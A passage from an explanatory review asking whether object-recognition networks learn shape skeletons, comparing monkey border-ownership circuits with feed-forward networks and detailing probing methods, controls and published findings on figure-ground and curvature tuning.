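If networks resemble monkeys, researchers might find many units that each respond to a fragment of the skeleton, mixed with information about surface form. They shouldn't expect to find a layer that contains a drawing of the skeleton. These recordings also concern solid objects, and the modelling paper *Neural dynamics of feedforward and feedback processing in figure-ground segregation* describes the evidence for three-dimensional medial-axis tuning as limited. A neuron's response to a skeleton fragment also doesn't show that the monkey uses it to recognise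 anything.

### A circuit that responds to the middle of an object

Neuroscientists have proposed a circuit that could produce something like a medial axis as a by-product of separating objects from their backgrounds. The circuit is meant to resolve an ambiguity about edges. Seen through a small window, a vertical edge with dark on the left and light on the right could be the right side of a dark square or the left side of a light one.

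Many neurons in monkey visual cortex, called border-ownership cells, respond differently depending on which side of an edge the object is on. Each cell responds to edges in one small region of the image, and responds more strongly when the object is on that cell's preferred side. The information about where the object is comes from far outside that region. *Figure–ground organization and the emergence of proto-objects in the visual cortex* (von der Heydt, 2015) reviews recordings of these cells, which are common in V2, an early visual area.

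According to *Cortical Dynamics of Figure-Ground Separation in Response to 2D Pictures*, the difference between the two cases also appears quickly, less than 25 milliseconds after the cells begin to respond, almost regardless of the object's size. Signals that spread sideways from neuron to neuron within an area would take longer for larger objects. In *A Neural Model of Figure–Ground Organization*, Craft, Schütze and colleagues (2007) raise this objection to earlier models and propose grouping cells instead. Connections between areas carry signals about ten times faster than sideways ones, as Eguchi and Stringer (2016) note, so a route through another group of cells can be faster.

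The circuit works in four steps:

1. An edge activates border-ownership cells for both of its sides, about equally at first.
2. Each grouping cell adds up the activity of border-ownership cells around one region of the image, but only of those whose preferred side faces the middle of that region.
3. A grouping cell centred on an object receives input from edges on several sides of it. A grouping cell centred on the background usually receives less.
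4. The active grouping cells send feedback that strengthens the border-ownership cells feeding them. The cells for the object's side of each edge therefore win.

The link to skeletons is easiest to see if each grouping cell collects its input from a ring. In the 6 by 2 rectangle, a ring of radius 1 around the centre touches both long sides, so the grouping cell there receives input from both. Around the point halfway between the centre and the lower side, a ring of radius 0.5 touches the lower side and a ring of radius 1.5 touches the upper one, but no single ring touches both. The rings of grouping cells with input from at least two sides therefore match Blum's maximal discs. The cells' positions trace the medial axis, and their ring sizes give the discs' radii. Real cells would have blurred rings, so they would mark the axis only roughly.

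David Ardila and colleagues made the connection explicit in a 2012 conference paper, *Medial axis generation in a model of perceptual organization*. Ayzenberg and colleagues cite it for the idea that feedback could also do the pruning, if attention selects only the relevant properties of a shape.

The border-ownership cells in this circuit have much better support than the grouping cells. Experimenters have recorded border-ownership cells in several visual areas, but *Analysis of spiking synchrony in visual cortex*, which uses grouping cells in its own model, calls them "so-far hypothetical". Grouping cells also aren't the only possible explanation. In *Global effects in Figure/Ground segregation by a model with only local interactions*, model cells with small windows separate objects from backgrounds by repeatedly exchanging signals with their neighbours.

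### What a feed-forward network lacks

A standard image-naming network is feed-forward, meaning that activity passes only from earlier layers to later ones. Such a network could have units that work like grouping cells, because adding up edge responses from a ring is a weighted sum. But it can't carry out step 4, because a later layer that has detected the middle of an object can't change the activations of edge units in earlier layers.

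This matters most in the early layers of convolutional networks, where a unit's window is too small to show which side of a long edge is the object. In monkeys, neurons signal this border ownership as early as V1 and V2. In *Visual cortical processing*, von der Heydt presents this as a challenge to the idea that vision builds up objects in stages. Researchers have also recorded stronger V1 responses along the medial axes of flat shapes, which some attribute to feedback from the inferotemporal cortex. A feed-forward convolutional network could produce similar responses only in its later layers.

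Without feedback, feed-forward networks lack a convenient way to compute skeletons, but their design doesn't rule it out. A network can imitate one cycle of feedback by passing the edge information forward and combining it with the grouping signal in a later layer. Each further cycle takes more layers, and the network has to preserve the exact positions of the edges throughout. Feedback isn't strictly necessary, though, since the erosion method computes a skeleton without it.

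The circuit models provide limited support for learned skeletons. *Figure-Ground Organization in Natural Scenes* (Hu, von der Heydt and Niebur, 2019) presents a version that works on photographs and compares it with V2 neurons. The model has fewer than ten adjustable parameters and needs no training, because its designers wired in the grouping cells and the feedback. It shows that the circuit can work, but not whether a network with millions of weights would develop anything similar by learning to name objects.

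### Cheaper ways to predict a label

Training rewards whatever predicts the label, which is also a reason to doubt that networks learn skeletons. If striped fur is enough to identify zebras in the training photographs, a network gains little from also representing how a zebra's legs join its body. Texture and short pieces of contour, such as the curve of an ear, can be detected in a small window of the image, whereas the skeleton of a wide shape requires a larger one.

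Partial solutions also differ in value. A crude stripe detector helps immediately, and training can improve it in small steps, whereas part of a skeleton computation may help very little until the rest is in place. A network could still learn skeletons, since a rough estimate of an object's middle might be useful too. But texture detectors can start reducing errors earlier, and once they have removed most of them, a skeleton has fewer left to correct.

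Skeletons also leave out information that labels can depend on. A pencil and a baseball bat have similar skeletons, and a dog's coat may indicate its breed better than the arrangement of its legs. A network could recover thickness and taper by adding the radius at each point of the skeleton, but it could also get them directly from the outline.

The evidence from biology doesn't overcome these objections, because brains and networks learn under different conditions. People and animals also need vision to pick things up and move around, so their shape skeletons may serve purposes that a network trained to name objects doesn't have. People's shape skeletons also may not come from learning names. *Perception of an object's global shape is best described by a model* reports that infants of 6 to 12 months, who understand about seven words, group unfamiliar objects by skeleton. If people have skeletons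 before they learn labels, we can learn little from people about whether training on labels produces skeletons.

People who think networks learn skeletons can reply that simple cues stop working when the images vary enough. Some networks do rely more on shape after training on pictures with altered textures. But this doesn't show that they learn skeletons, because they could be using many separate pieces of outline.

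### What each view predicts

If learning to name objects encourages a network to learn skeletons, the medial axis should be easier to read out from a trained network than from an untrained control. Some of the trained network's units should respond in the middle of a shape, far from any edge, in both narrow and wide shapes. Their responses should follow a pruned skeleton, so a small notch would have little effect. The network should also treat two objects with the same skeleton as similar even when their surface forms differ, and damaging the skeleton information should make it worse at naming objects.

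If simpler cues are enough, a probe might still find the axis, but no more easily than it could from edges and distances alone. Apparent responses to the axis should fade once a shape is wider than the units' receptive fields. Changing the texture or surface form should affect the network's judgements more than rearranging the parts would, and removing the skeleton information should have little effect on its performance.

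The two views also lead to different predictions about training data. If networks rely on easier cues such as texture and local contour whenever those work, any skeletons should be most likely in networks whose training images make those cues unreliable. If skeletons are instead the best way to handle bending and varied objects, they should also appear after training on ordinary photographs.

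## How does one look for a skeleton in a network's activations?

Researchers have three main ways to test predictions like these. They can compare a single unit's activations with a drawing of the skeleton, train a probe to recover the skeleton from all the units at a location, or record a unit while changing a shape's skeleton, width and outline separately. (None of these shows whether the network uses a skeleton, which takes an intervention such as ablation. Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, compares whole objects instead of locations within them.)

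All three can find an apparent skeleton in a network that doesn't compute one, because the middle of an object also differs from the rest of it in simpler ways. It is far from the edges, and in most photographs it is near the centre of the frame, so most of the work goes into controlling for these differences.

### Matching a unit to a skeleton mask

A convolutional unit applies the same weights at every position, so its activations form a coarse picture called an activation map. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, compare these maps with images in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each concept, such as "dog" or "striped". The method has four steps:

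1. Run the network on all the images and record the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 percent of locations across the whole collection.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image, filling in values between the original ones, and keep the region that reaches the threshold.
4. Measure how well these regions overlap with the mask for each concept.

The overlap score, called intersection over union, is

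$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|},$$

where $M_k(x)$ is the region that unit $k$ marks in image $x$ and $L_c(x)$ is the mask for concept $c$. A perfect match scores 1. Zhou and colleagues count a unit as a detector for a concept if its score exceeds 0.04.

In *Network Dissection*, the original account of the method, Bau, Zhou and colleagues use a collection with labels for 1,197 concepts. These cover colours, materials, textures, parts, objects and scenes, but not skeletons. They warn that a unit will score poorly if its concept is missing from the labels, so a researcher looking for skeletons has to add skeleton masks, computed from the object outlines with a stated pruning rule.

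The standard settings also suit regions better than thin lines. Suppose an image is 224 pixels square, the unit's map has 14 by 14 cells, and the skeleton is a straight line 160 pixels long and one pixel wide, which crosses 10 cells. With the 0.5 percent threshold, the unit can mark only about one cell per image. If that cell becomes a solid 16-by-16-pixel block, it covers 16 of the line's 160 pixels, and the score is 16/400, or 0.04, so even a unit that responds only on the skeleton would barely reach the cut-off.

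Thickening the line to 16 pixels and letting the unit mark more cells solves this problem but creates another. A unit that responds to a whole bar 32 pixels wide now scores 0.5 as a skeleton detector, although it has only separated the bar from the background. Even with the original thin line, a unit that fills a bar 24 pixels wide scores 1/24, or about 0.042, which passes. A unit's score for the skeleton mask therefore means little without its score for the whole object.

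A unit's label is also only the best match available. Zhou and colleagues asked people whether the method's labels described the images that most activated each unit. In the last convolutional layer of a scene-recognition network, people accepted 71 percent of the labels, compared with 91 percent of labels written by other people. For one unit, the method chose "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". A unit that best matches "skeleton" might similarly respond to something simpler.

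Another check is to mix the units at random. Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of one layer, which replaces each unit with a weighted sum of all of them and loses no information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent. If skeleton detectors also disappear after rotation, the match is a property of those particular units. If they survive, many arbitrary mixtures of units match the skeleton about equally well, and it would be misleading to single out one unit as a skeleton detector.

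In the same experiment, once the later layers were retrained, the network classified scenes about as accurately from the rotated units (51.7 percent) as from the originals (51.9 percent). A negative result therefore doesn't rule out a skeleton, because a network could have a usable one spread over many units, none of which matches the mask.

### Training a probe at each patch

A linear probe can find information that is spread out in this way. In the 196-patch vision transformer described earlier, the probe takes a weighted sum of each patch's 768 activations, using the same weights for every patch. A researcher trains a separate probe for each layer on one set of shapes and tests it on another. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) identifies eight places within each layer where a probe could be attached and notes that the usual choice is the layer's final output.

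The probe can estimate the average value of the distance map within each patch, or it can classify each patch by whether the skeleton passes through it.

Accuracy can be a misleading measure of classification when few patches contain the skeleton. If the skeleton crosses 10 of the 196 patches, a probe that labels every patch "no" is right on 186 of them, or 95 percent. A probe that finds 8 of the 10 skeleton patches and wrongly marks 12 others is more useful, but its accuracy is only 93 percent.

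Average precision avoids this problem. To calculate it, one ranks the patches by the probe's output and, at each true skeleton patch, finds the share of patches up to and including that one that are on the skeleton. The score is the average of these shares. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, explain that random guessing scores the proportion of positive cases, which here is 10/196, or about 0.05.

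They also warn against relying on ROC curves, which plot the share of positives found against the share of negatives wrongly marked. The probe with 12 false alarms marks 20 patches in total, so most of its marks are wrong. It still looks excellent on an ROC curve, because it finds 80 percent of the skeleton patches and wrongly marks only 6 percent of the others.

Average precision can't be compared directly between tasks, because its chance level depends on how many patches contain the target. Sanghavi also trained probes to find patches that contain object boundaries, and the best one scored 0.833. In that test, 34 percent of the patches contained a boundary, so chance was about 0.34. If a skeleton crossed 5 percent of patches, a score of 0.4 would be eight times chance.

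### When the skeleton falls between patches

The labels can also be misleading. Suppose a vertical bar 32 pixels wide covers exactly two columns of 16-pixel patches. Its centre line runs along the boundary between them. Software that draws the skeleton one pixel wide has to put it in one of the columns, so it might label the left column "skeleton" and the right column "not skeleton". The two columns are mirror images, and their labels differ because of how the software breaks ties.

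The erosion method leaves a two-pixel-wide line in a bar of even width, so it labels both columns as skeleton. The skeleton labels are then identical to the labels for the bar itself, so a probe that only separates objects from backgrounds would get a perfect score.

Moving the bar 8 pixels to the right puts its centre line down the middle of one column, with a half-filled column on either side. The labels are now clear, although the shape hasn't changed. The distance map also depends on position. In the original position, both columns have an average distance of 8 pixels, so there is no ridge. After the move, the three columns average 2, 12 and 2 pixels, counting background pixels as zero.

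Experimenters can reduce the problem by placing shapes at random offsets, using some wide shapes, and leaving out patches whose label would change if the skeleton moved by a pixel or two. They could also require more than one skeleton pixel for a positive label. Sanghavi labelled a patch positive for boundaries if it contained even one boundary pixel, and notes that this rule treats a patch that barely touches a boundary the same as one centred on a strong edge.

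### How a blur can look like a skeleton

A probe or a unit can pass all these checks and still respond only to a blurred version of the shape. Consider a cross-section of a filled bar 5 pixels wide, with 1 for each pixel inside and 0 for each pixel outside. Replacing each value with the average of the 5 pixels centred on it gives

$$\tfrac{1}{5}\,(1,\,2,\,3,\,4,\,5,\,4,\,3,\,2,\,1).$$

The average only counts nearby dark pixels, but its highest value is exactly on the centre line. An experimenter who tested only this bar might wrongly conclude that the average computes a medial axis.

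The same average over a bar 9 pixels wide gives

$$\tfrac{1}{5}\,(1,\,2,\,3,\,4,\,5,\,5,\,5,\,5,\,5,\,4,\,3,\,2,\,1).$$

The peak is now a flat top 5 pixels wide, because the window fits inside the bar at five positions. A ridge at one bar width is therefore no evidence of a skeleton. Any unit whose weights are mostly positive blurs its input by computing a rough local average, and some units in an untrained network will have such weights by chance.

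Testing two widths isn't enough either. A 9-pixel average peaks at the centre of the 9-wide bar, so adding it to the 5-pixel average produces a peak at the centre of each bar. A probe could compute this sum by combining units with different window sizes. However, the sum is 1.56 at the centre of the narrow bar and 1.89 one pixel away from the centre of the wide one. Any cut-off low enough to include the narrow bar's axis also includes points beside the wide bar's axis. The experimenter can detect this with average precision by ranking locations from bars of different widths together.

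Outline drawings remove the dark interior that makes the blur work. If the 9-wide bar has only a one-pixel line along each side, the 5-pixel average is zero at the centre and higher near the lines. The ridge has become a valley. But on an outline of the 5-wide bar, the average is

$$\tfrac{1}{5}\,(1,\,1,\,1,\,1,\,2,\,1,\,1,\,1,\,1),$$

which peaks at the centre again, because only there does the window reach both lines. Experimenters therefore have to vary the width of outline drawings as well, including widths larger than the unit's window and widths that the probe hasn't seen in training.

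### Changing skeleton, width and outline separately

Recording single units allows a more direct test. The experimenter draws shapes with every combination of several skeletons (such as a straight line, a bent line or a Y), widths and outlines (such as smooth, tapered or slightly wavy). A unit that represents part of a skeleton should respond differently to different skeletons, but similarly to shapes that have the same skeleton and different widths or outlines.

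It is important to look at the combinations and not just the averages. The table gives invented responses for two units.

| Unit | Straight, thin | Straight, thick | Bent, thin | Bent, thick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both units respond more strongly to straight shapes on average. Unit A does so at both widths, as a skeleton unit should, but unit B responds strongly only to shapes that are both thin and straight. Unit B might simply detect a pair of nearby parallel edges.

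In a convolutional network, the experimenter can also record a unit's response at every position across the shape. If the unit marks the axis, its peak should stay on the centre line as the shape widens. A unit that detects something at a fixed distance from an edge would instead show two peaks that move apart.

Widening a shape without changing its skeleton also increases its area, so a response that grows with width might just reflect the amount of black in the image. Outline drawings reduce this problem, because the length of the lines hardly changes as a long bar gets wider. Wavy outlines test whether the unit ignores the skeleton branches that pruning removes.

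In *Shape Selectivity of Middle Superior Temporal Sulcus Body Patch Neurons*, Kalfas, Kumar and Vogels (2017) used each neuron's responses to choose shapes, as Hung and colleagues did, but in a region of monkey cortex that responds strongly to pictures of bodies. People rated only 40 percent of the shapes that drew the strongest responses as animal-like, so knowing where a neuron is and which shape it responds to most isn't enough to determine what it represents.

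This kind of search helps find promising shapes, but it can fail to separate the effects of skeleton and width. If a unit responds most to thin, branching shapes, the search will produce many of them and few thick ones. With a network, an experimenter can run the search and then draw all the missing combinations of skeleton and width around the best shape. As a check on texture, Kalfas and colleagues also note that the neurons in this region have similar preferences for textured images and plain silhouettes.

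### Controls on the probe and the network

A probe's high score could come from the pixels, the network's architecture, the position of the patch or the probe's own learning, so each of these needs its own control.

One control runs the same probe on each patch's raw pixels instead of its activations. A colour patch of 16 by 16 pixels has 768 values, so both probes have the same number of weights. If a leg is only 10 pixels wide, a single patch can contain both of its sides, and the pixels may be enough to locate the axis. But inside a wide black bar, patches on and off the axis are identical. Experimenters should therefore report a separate score for patches that lie entirely inside the shape, where a raw-pixel probe can't beat chance. A second version of this control gives the probe silhouettes blurred at several widths.

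An untrained network, used as a control, often does much better than chance. In Sanghavi's boundary test, it scored about 0.60 where chance was 0.34. Random weights still combine information from different parts of the image, and a trained probe can use that information. An experimenter who compared the trained network only with chance would wrongly attribute this part of the score to training.

Photographers tend to put objects in the middle of the frame, so skeletons are more common there too. A vision transformer's activations include information about where each patch is, so a probe could predict skeletons partly from position. In *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026), a study of how 25 networks separate objects from backgrounds, a fixed map of how often each location contained an object in the training photographs classified 79.8 percent of test patches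 correctly, without using the test images. The probes scored between 95.8 and 98.2 percent. The equivalent control for skeletons is a map of how often the skeleton crosses each patch.

The **scrambled-label control** measures how much a probe can learn by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed it for language networks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, then gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the probes again. Every occurrence of a word kept the same random label, so a probe could succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its label. They call the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones selectivity.

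A linear probe identified 97.2 percent of the real labels and 71.2 percent of the random ones. Its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A more flexible probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the flexible one could have memorised most of its answers. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and hardly affected its accuracy on the real labels.

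Hewitt and Liang also found that comparing a trained network with an untrained one can give a different result when probes are judged by selectivity instead of accuracy. Linear probes were about equally accurate on an untrained network (96.3 percent) and on the second layer of a trained one (96.6 percent), but their selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on the trained layer. Apparently, the untrained network made individual words easier to recognise, while the trained layer gave the probes information they could use with less memorising of words.

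Images have no vocabulary, so the control needs adapting. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) provides two versions for language models that carry over well to images. The first gives every position a fixed random label. On a patch grid, this would mean randomly choosing 10 of the 196 positions and labeling them "skeleton" in every image, which tests how easily the probe can read position. The second shuffles the real labels at each position among the images, so the top-left patch in one image would get the label of the top-left patch in another. The labels would keep their usual positions but no longer match the shapes. If a probe does no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, it has learned only where skeletons tend to be and nothing about the shape in each image.

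Selectivity also has problems. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probing method scored 74.48 percent on random labels, so it looked like the least selective method tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The researchers questioned the assumption that a network's activations can't help with random labels. This matters for the patch grid because a vision transformer records position, which makes fixed random labels for each position easy to learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a random-label task only memorises, so the task may be too unlike the real one for a fair comparison.

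High selectivity also doesn't identify which property the probe has found. A probe that reads a blurred silhouette could do well on real skeleton labels and badly on shuffled ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for interpreting networks, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the target property, but that inference is too strong for skeletons.

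### Testing on new textures and shapes

Training and testing a probe on similar images can hide its reliance on texture. To avoid this, *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* trains probes on photographs and tests them, without retraining, on versions with random textures or colours. For one network, BEiT-3-L, probe accuracy was 98.1 percent on the photographs and 98.6 percent on the altered versions, while for another, FlexiViT-B, it fell from 95.8 to 85.8 percent. Probes on early layers did fairly well on the photographs but were around chance on the altered images, so they had probably relied on superficial cues.

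A skeleton probe should pass the same test, and it should also work on kinds of shape it hasn't seen. For example, an experimenter could train it on animals and test it on letters, or train it on filled shapes and test it on outlines. The experimenter could also fill the two sides of a bar with different textures that meet away from the centre line. A signal that follows the object would still produce one ridge, while a signal that follows patches of texture would produce two.

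If the probe fails on new shapes, retraining it on them helps explain why. When the figure-ground study tested its probes on parallel stripes, the probe for BEiT-3-L classified 63.5 percent of patches correctly, hardly better than the 62.7 percent from a simple rule based on area. A new probe trained on the stripes reached 91.8 percent, so the information was in the activations but the original probe had not captured it. A skeleton probe that needed retraining for every new kind of shape would suggest several separate cues rather than a general skeleton.

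### Ruling out the closest rivals

Some signals resemble a skeleton so closely that they need separate tests. The table gives the values that four signals would have at each pixel inside the two bars, with the blur multiplied by 5 to avoid fractions.

| Signal | Bar 5 pixels wide | Bar 9 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
| Skeleton | 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| Distance map | 1 2 3 2 1 | 1 2 3 4 5 4 3 2 1 |
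| Segmentation mask | 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 |
| 5-pixel blur | 3 4 5 4 3 | 3 4 5 5 5 5 5 4 3 |

A segmentation mask marks every pixel of an object. Suppose the object covers 40 patches, 10 of which contain its skeleton. A probe that gives all 40 the same high score and the background a low one has an average precision of 0.25 for the skeleton. This is five times chance, even though the probe doesn't distinguish the object's middle from its sides. Evaluating the probe only on patches inside the object raises the chance level to 0.25 and removes this advantage.

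The distance map is harder to rule out, because its ridge lies exactly on the axis at every width. But its value on the axis is 3 in the narrow bar and 5 in the wide one, while a skeleton signal has the same value in both. With a cut-off of 3, the distance map therefore marks only the axis of the narrow bar but five pixels across the wide one.

The probe must also read only one location at a time. If it can combine neighbouring locations, it can compute

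$$2D(x) - D(x-1) - D(x+1),$$

which is 2 on the centre line of either bar and 0 everywhere else inside. This is only a weighted sum, so the probe would still be linear, and it would find the axis perfectly. But the network would have supplied a distance map, and the probe would have turned it into a skeleton.

An even stricter test compares patches whose pixels have the same average distance from the boundary. In a bar 56 pixels wide, with its centre line down the middle of a column of patches, the average distance in that column is 24 pixels. In a bar 80 pixels wide that exactly covers five columns, the average in the second column is also 24. Both patches are completely black, but only the one in the narrower bar contains the axis. If a probe can tell the two patches apart in many such pairs, it isn't relying on the mask or the average distance. It could still use a wide blur, which takes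 in more background around the narrower bar, so the blurred-silhouette control has to be tested on the same pairs.

Across a bar's width, a skeleton signal and a signal for the object's centre both peak in the middle. Along its length, the skeleton signal stays high most of the way, while the centre signal fades towards the ends. Curved and hollow shapes separate the two signals further. A ring's skeleton is a circle within the band, but the ring's centre is in the hole. The centre of mass of a thin L with equal arms also lies outside the shape.

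Finally, a signal might mark the midline between any two parallel edges, even with no object between them. Two black bars separated by a white gap can test this. A skeleton of the objects should run through the bars and leave the gap empty, while a detector of parallel edges would also respond in the gap. Reversing the colours checks that the signal isn't just following the darker region.

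## What have probes and single-unit recordings found?

Nobody seems to have run the most direct test, which is to take a network trained on another task, keep its weights fixed and probe each layer for the medial axis. A limited search of preprints and biomedical journals found no such study. It also found no probes of the distance map, though it didn't include a separate search for them. Such studies may exist, but for now the evidence is indirect.

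Engineers have built skeleton detectors that closely resemble the missing probe experiment. Most recent methods for extracting skeletons from photographs learn from labelled examples, according to *Appearance Shock Grammar for Fast Medial Axis Extraction from Real Images* (2020). *Adaptive Linear Span Network for Object Skeleton Detection* (2020) describes the typical design as a pretrained convolutional network (the backbone) with 1-by-1 convolutions attached to detect skeleton pixels. A 1-by-1 convolution has the same form as a linear probe because it takes a weighted sum of the activations at a single location. However, the backbones of the detectors described earlier were also retrained. The missing experiment would freeze the backbone and include an untrained network as a control.

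### Telling an object from its background

A network that computes an object's skeleton has to know which side of each edge the object is on. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* tests whether networks get this information from shape or from texture. The researchers trained linear probes to label patches as object or background in photographs, then tested them on copies with random textures or colours. In some copies, a straight line also divided the object into two differently filled parts, so a probe couldn't succeed by picking out one uniform region.

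The table gives the percentage of patches classified correctly for eight of the 25 networks, each the larger version of its type. The last column comes from a separate test with random shapes that don't depict anything recognisable.

| Network | Training task | Photographs | Altered photographs | Random shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT-3-L | Fill in hidden parts of images and text, then name objects | 98.1 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
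| EVA-02-L | Predict another network's features for hidden patches | 97.8 | 97.5 | 98.1 |
| DINOv3-L | Self-distillation, which needs no labels | 97.4 | 96.7 | 96.8 |
| CLIP-L | Match images to text | 97.0 | 96.6 | 96.1 |
| MAE-L | Fill in hidden patches | 98.1 | 94.7 | 93.1 |
| DeiT-3-L | Name objects | 98.2 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| AugReg-L | Name objects | 97.1 | 90.9 | 86.7 |
| FlexiViT-L | Name objects | 97.3 | 89.5 | 82.7 |

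Changing the textures made almost no difference to the first four networks. It mattered more for the three trained only to name objects, which are the most relevant here, although DeiT-3-L did about as well as MAE-L. The activations of these three networks still contained the information, since new probes trained on the altered photographs reached 97.6 percent for AugReg-L and 98.3 percent for FlexiViT-L. The original probes had apparently relied partly on cues that work only in ordinary photographs.

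The altered photographs are a weaker test than they seem, because size is usually enough to pick out the object. A simple rule that receives the true outlines of the regions and chooses the object by area alone scored 94.4 percent, higher than the probes for nine of the 25 networks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks, which had to find the regions themselves.

The results on random shapes are more convincing because the researchers chose the shapes' sizes and positions so that such rules would work poorly. The area rule scored only 66.0 percent on these shapes, and a map of where objects usually appear scored 72.1 percent. The probes for all 25 networks did better than both. Many networks therefore seem to represent a region as an object because background surrounds it.

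A patch deep inside a random shape contains only texture or colour, so its activations can indicate that it belongs to the object only if the network has brought in information from elsewhere in the image. A skeleton requires communication over similar distances. Training accounts for most of the result, since probes on networks with random weights did much worse. But a network can tell that a patch is surrounded without comparing its distance to the boundary on each side, which it would need to do to find a skeleton.

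### Symmetric and parallel edges

Two other tests in the figure-ground study are more closely related to the geometry of a skeleton. In the symmetry test, three wavy edges divided the image into four columns, and two neighbouring edges were mirror images. The main line of the skeleton between these two edges is straight, because every point on the line of symmetry is equally far from both. In the parallelism test, the images contained curved stripes of constant width, which have a constant radius along their medial axes as long as they don't bend too sharply.

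The probes trained on photographs showed no clear tendency to label the symmetric regions as objects. They scored between 50.1 and 56.7 percent, compared with 52.3 percent for the area rule. On parallel stripes, the best network, DINOv2-L, scored 65.2 percent, only slightly higher than the area rule.

These low scores aren't strong evidence against skeletons. A network could compute the axis of every column and still have no reason to treat the column with the straight axis as the object. (Psychologists also disagree about how much symmetry helps people to separate objects from backgrounds.)

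Retraining the probes on the symmetry images raised their scores to between 60.7 and 81.8 percent, with DINOv2-L again the best. Each column is about a quarter of the image wide, so many patches inside it touch neither edge. For a probe to recognise the symmetric region from those patches, their activations must combine information about edges on both sides. Of these results, this one comes closest to the comparison that defines a medial axis.

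However, the label was the same across a column's width, so a probe could succeed if the activations encoded whether two edges matched, or how the column's width varied, even if they didn't encode where its middle was.

The study also excluded every patch that contained both object and background. This made the labels unambiguous but left out parts narrower than a patch, such as the legs of a small animal. A skeleton would be most informative about an object's structure in thin parts like these.

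### Units tuned to curved boundaries

Probes combine all the activations at a location, so they don't show what any single unit responds to. In *‘Artiphysiology’ reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) studied units one at a time, as physiologists study neurons. They used AlexNet, a 2012 convolutional network with eight main layers, trained to name objects in photographs. They compared its units with neurons in V4, an intermediate area of monkey visual cortex where many neurons respond to a particular curve at a particular place on an object's boundary.

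They showed the network 51 simple white shapes on a black background, most of them at several rotations, for a total of 362 images. For each unit, they fitted a model that describes its preference as the product of two bell curves,

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(c-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-\mu_a)^2}{2\sigma_a^2}\right),$$

where $c$ is the curvature at a point on the boundary and $a$ is the direction of that point from the shape's centre. The model's preferred curvature and direction are $\mu_c$ and $\mu_a$, and the two values of $\sigma$ set how selective the unit is. One unit in the second layer, for example, preferred a sharp point at the upper left. The model's predictions for this unit had a correlation of 0.78 with its actual responses.

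Many units fitted about as well as V4 neurons. In every layer after the first, the median correlation was somewhat higher than in V4, but it was lower once the researchers corrected for noise in the monkey recordings. In an untrained network, only about 14 percent of units had a correlation above 0.5, and none reached the highest values found in the trained network. The training labels named each photograph's category but did not mark boundaries, so the network learned this tuning as a by-product of naming objects.

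The model could not fit just any set of responses. Its correlation with the real responses was above 0.07 for 99 percent of units, but fell below 0.07 for 99 percent when Pospisil and colleagues shuffled each unit's responses among the 362 images.

A good fit to centred shapes doesn't mean that a unit detects an object's boundary. When the researchers moved the shapes 13 pixels to the left, the second-layer unit still responded strongly, but its preferences among them were almost unrelated to its earlier ones. In photographs, it responded most to lines in one orientation, including lines in textures. Only the last four layers roughly matched or exceeded V4's consistency across positions. Training affected this consistency more than it affected the curvature fits.

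Photographs gave the clearest examples in the third to fifth layers. One unit there responded to the lower borders of light objects, especially dogs' paws, and another to upward points such as wolves' ears and steeples. In the last three layers, shape only partly determined how units responded. For the ten units most like V4 neurons in each of these layers, the best photograph produced a response at least four times as strong as the best simple shape.

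Some units in the middle layers seemed to detect whole circles. The medial axis of a disc is its centre, so a unit that responds to a circle around its own position resembles a grouping cell with a ring of one size. To mark the axis of other shapes, it would also have to respond between the two sides of a bar as wide as the circle. The researchers were studying curvature and don't report testing this.

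More recent networks may be more sensitive to the shapes of natural objects. In a conference abstract, Wube, Majaj and Oleskiw (2026), in *Natural shape features facilitate object representation in cortical area V4*, describe linear classifiers that identified which silhouette a monkey was looking at from 96 electrodes in V4. The classifiers were twice as accurate for natural shapes as for synthetic ones that lacked natural features. AlexNet and VGG had intermediate layers with a smaller advantage of the same kind. In ConvNeXt, a newer network, natural features increased accuracy by 43.5 percent for local cues such as curvature and by 63.1 percent for global ones. (The abstract calls ConvNeXt a transformer, but it is a convolutional network.)

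Natural silhouettes differ from synthetic ones in many ways besides their skeletons, so the global advantage could have other causes. The abstract also gives no results for untrained networks, which could show whether the advantage came from training.

### Why edges and curves are not enough

A network could register an object's inside, its edges and their curvature without computing its skeleton. Three rectangles, all 6 units long and 2, 4 and 6 units high, illustrate this.

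In all three rectangles, the edge at the middle of the lower side is straight and the object lies above it. A unit that signals only the edge's curvature or which side the object is on would therefore respond identically to all three. But the distance from the midpoint up to the medial axis is 1 in the first rectangle, 2 in the second and 3 in the third.

The point 1 unit above the middle of the lower side is inside all three rectangles, so a perfect figure-ground probe gives it the same label each time. It lies on the axis only in the first rectangle, because in the other two it is closer to the lower side than to any other side.

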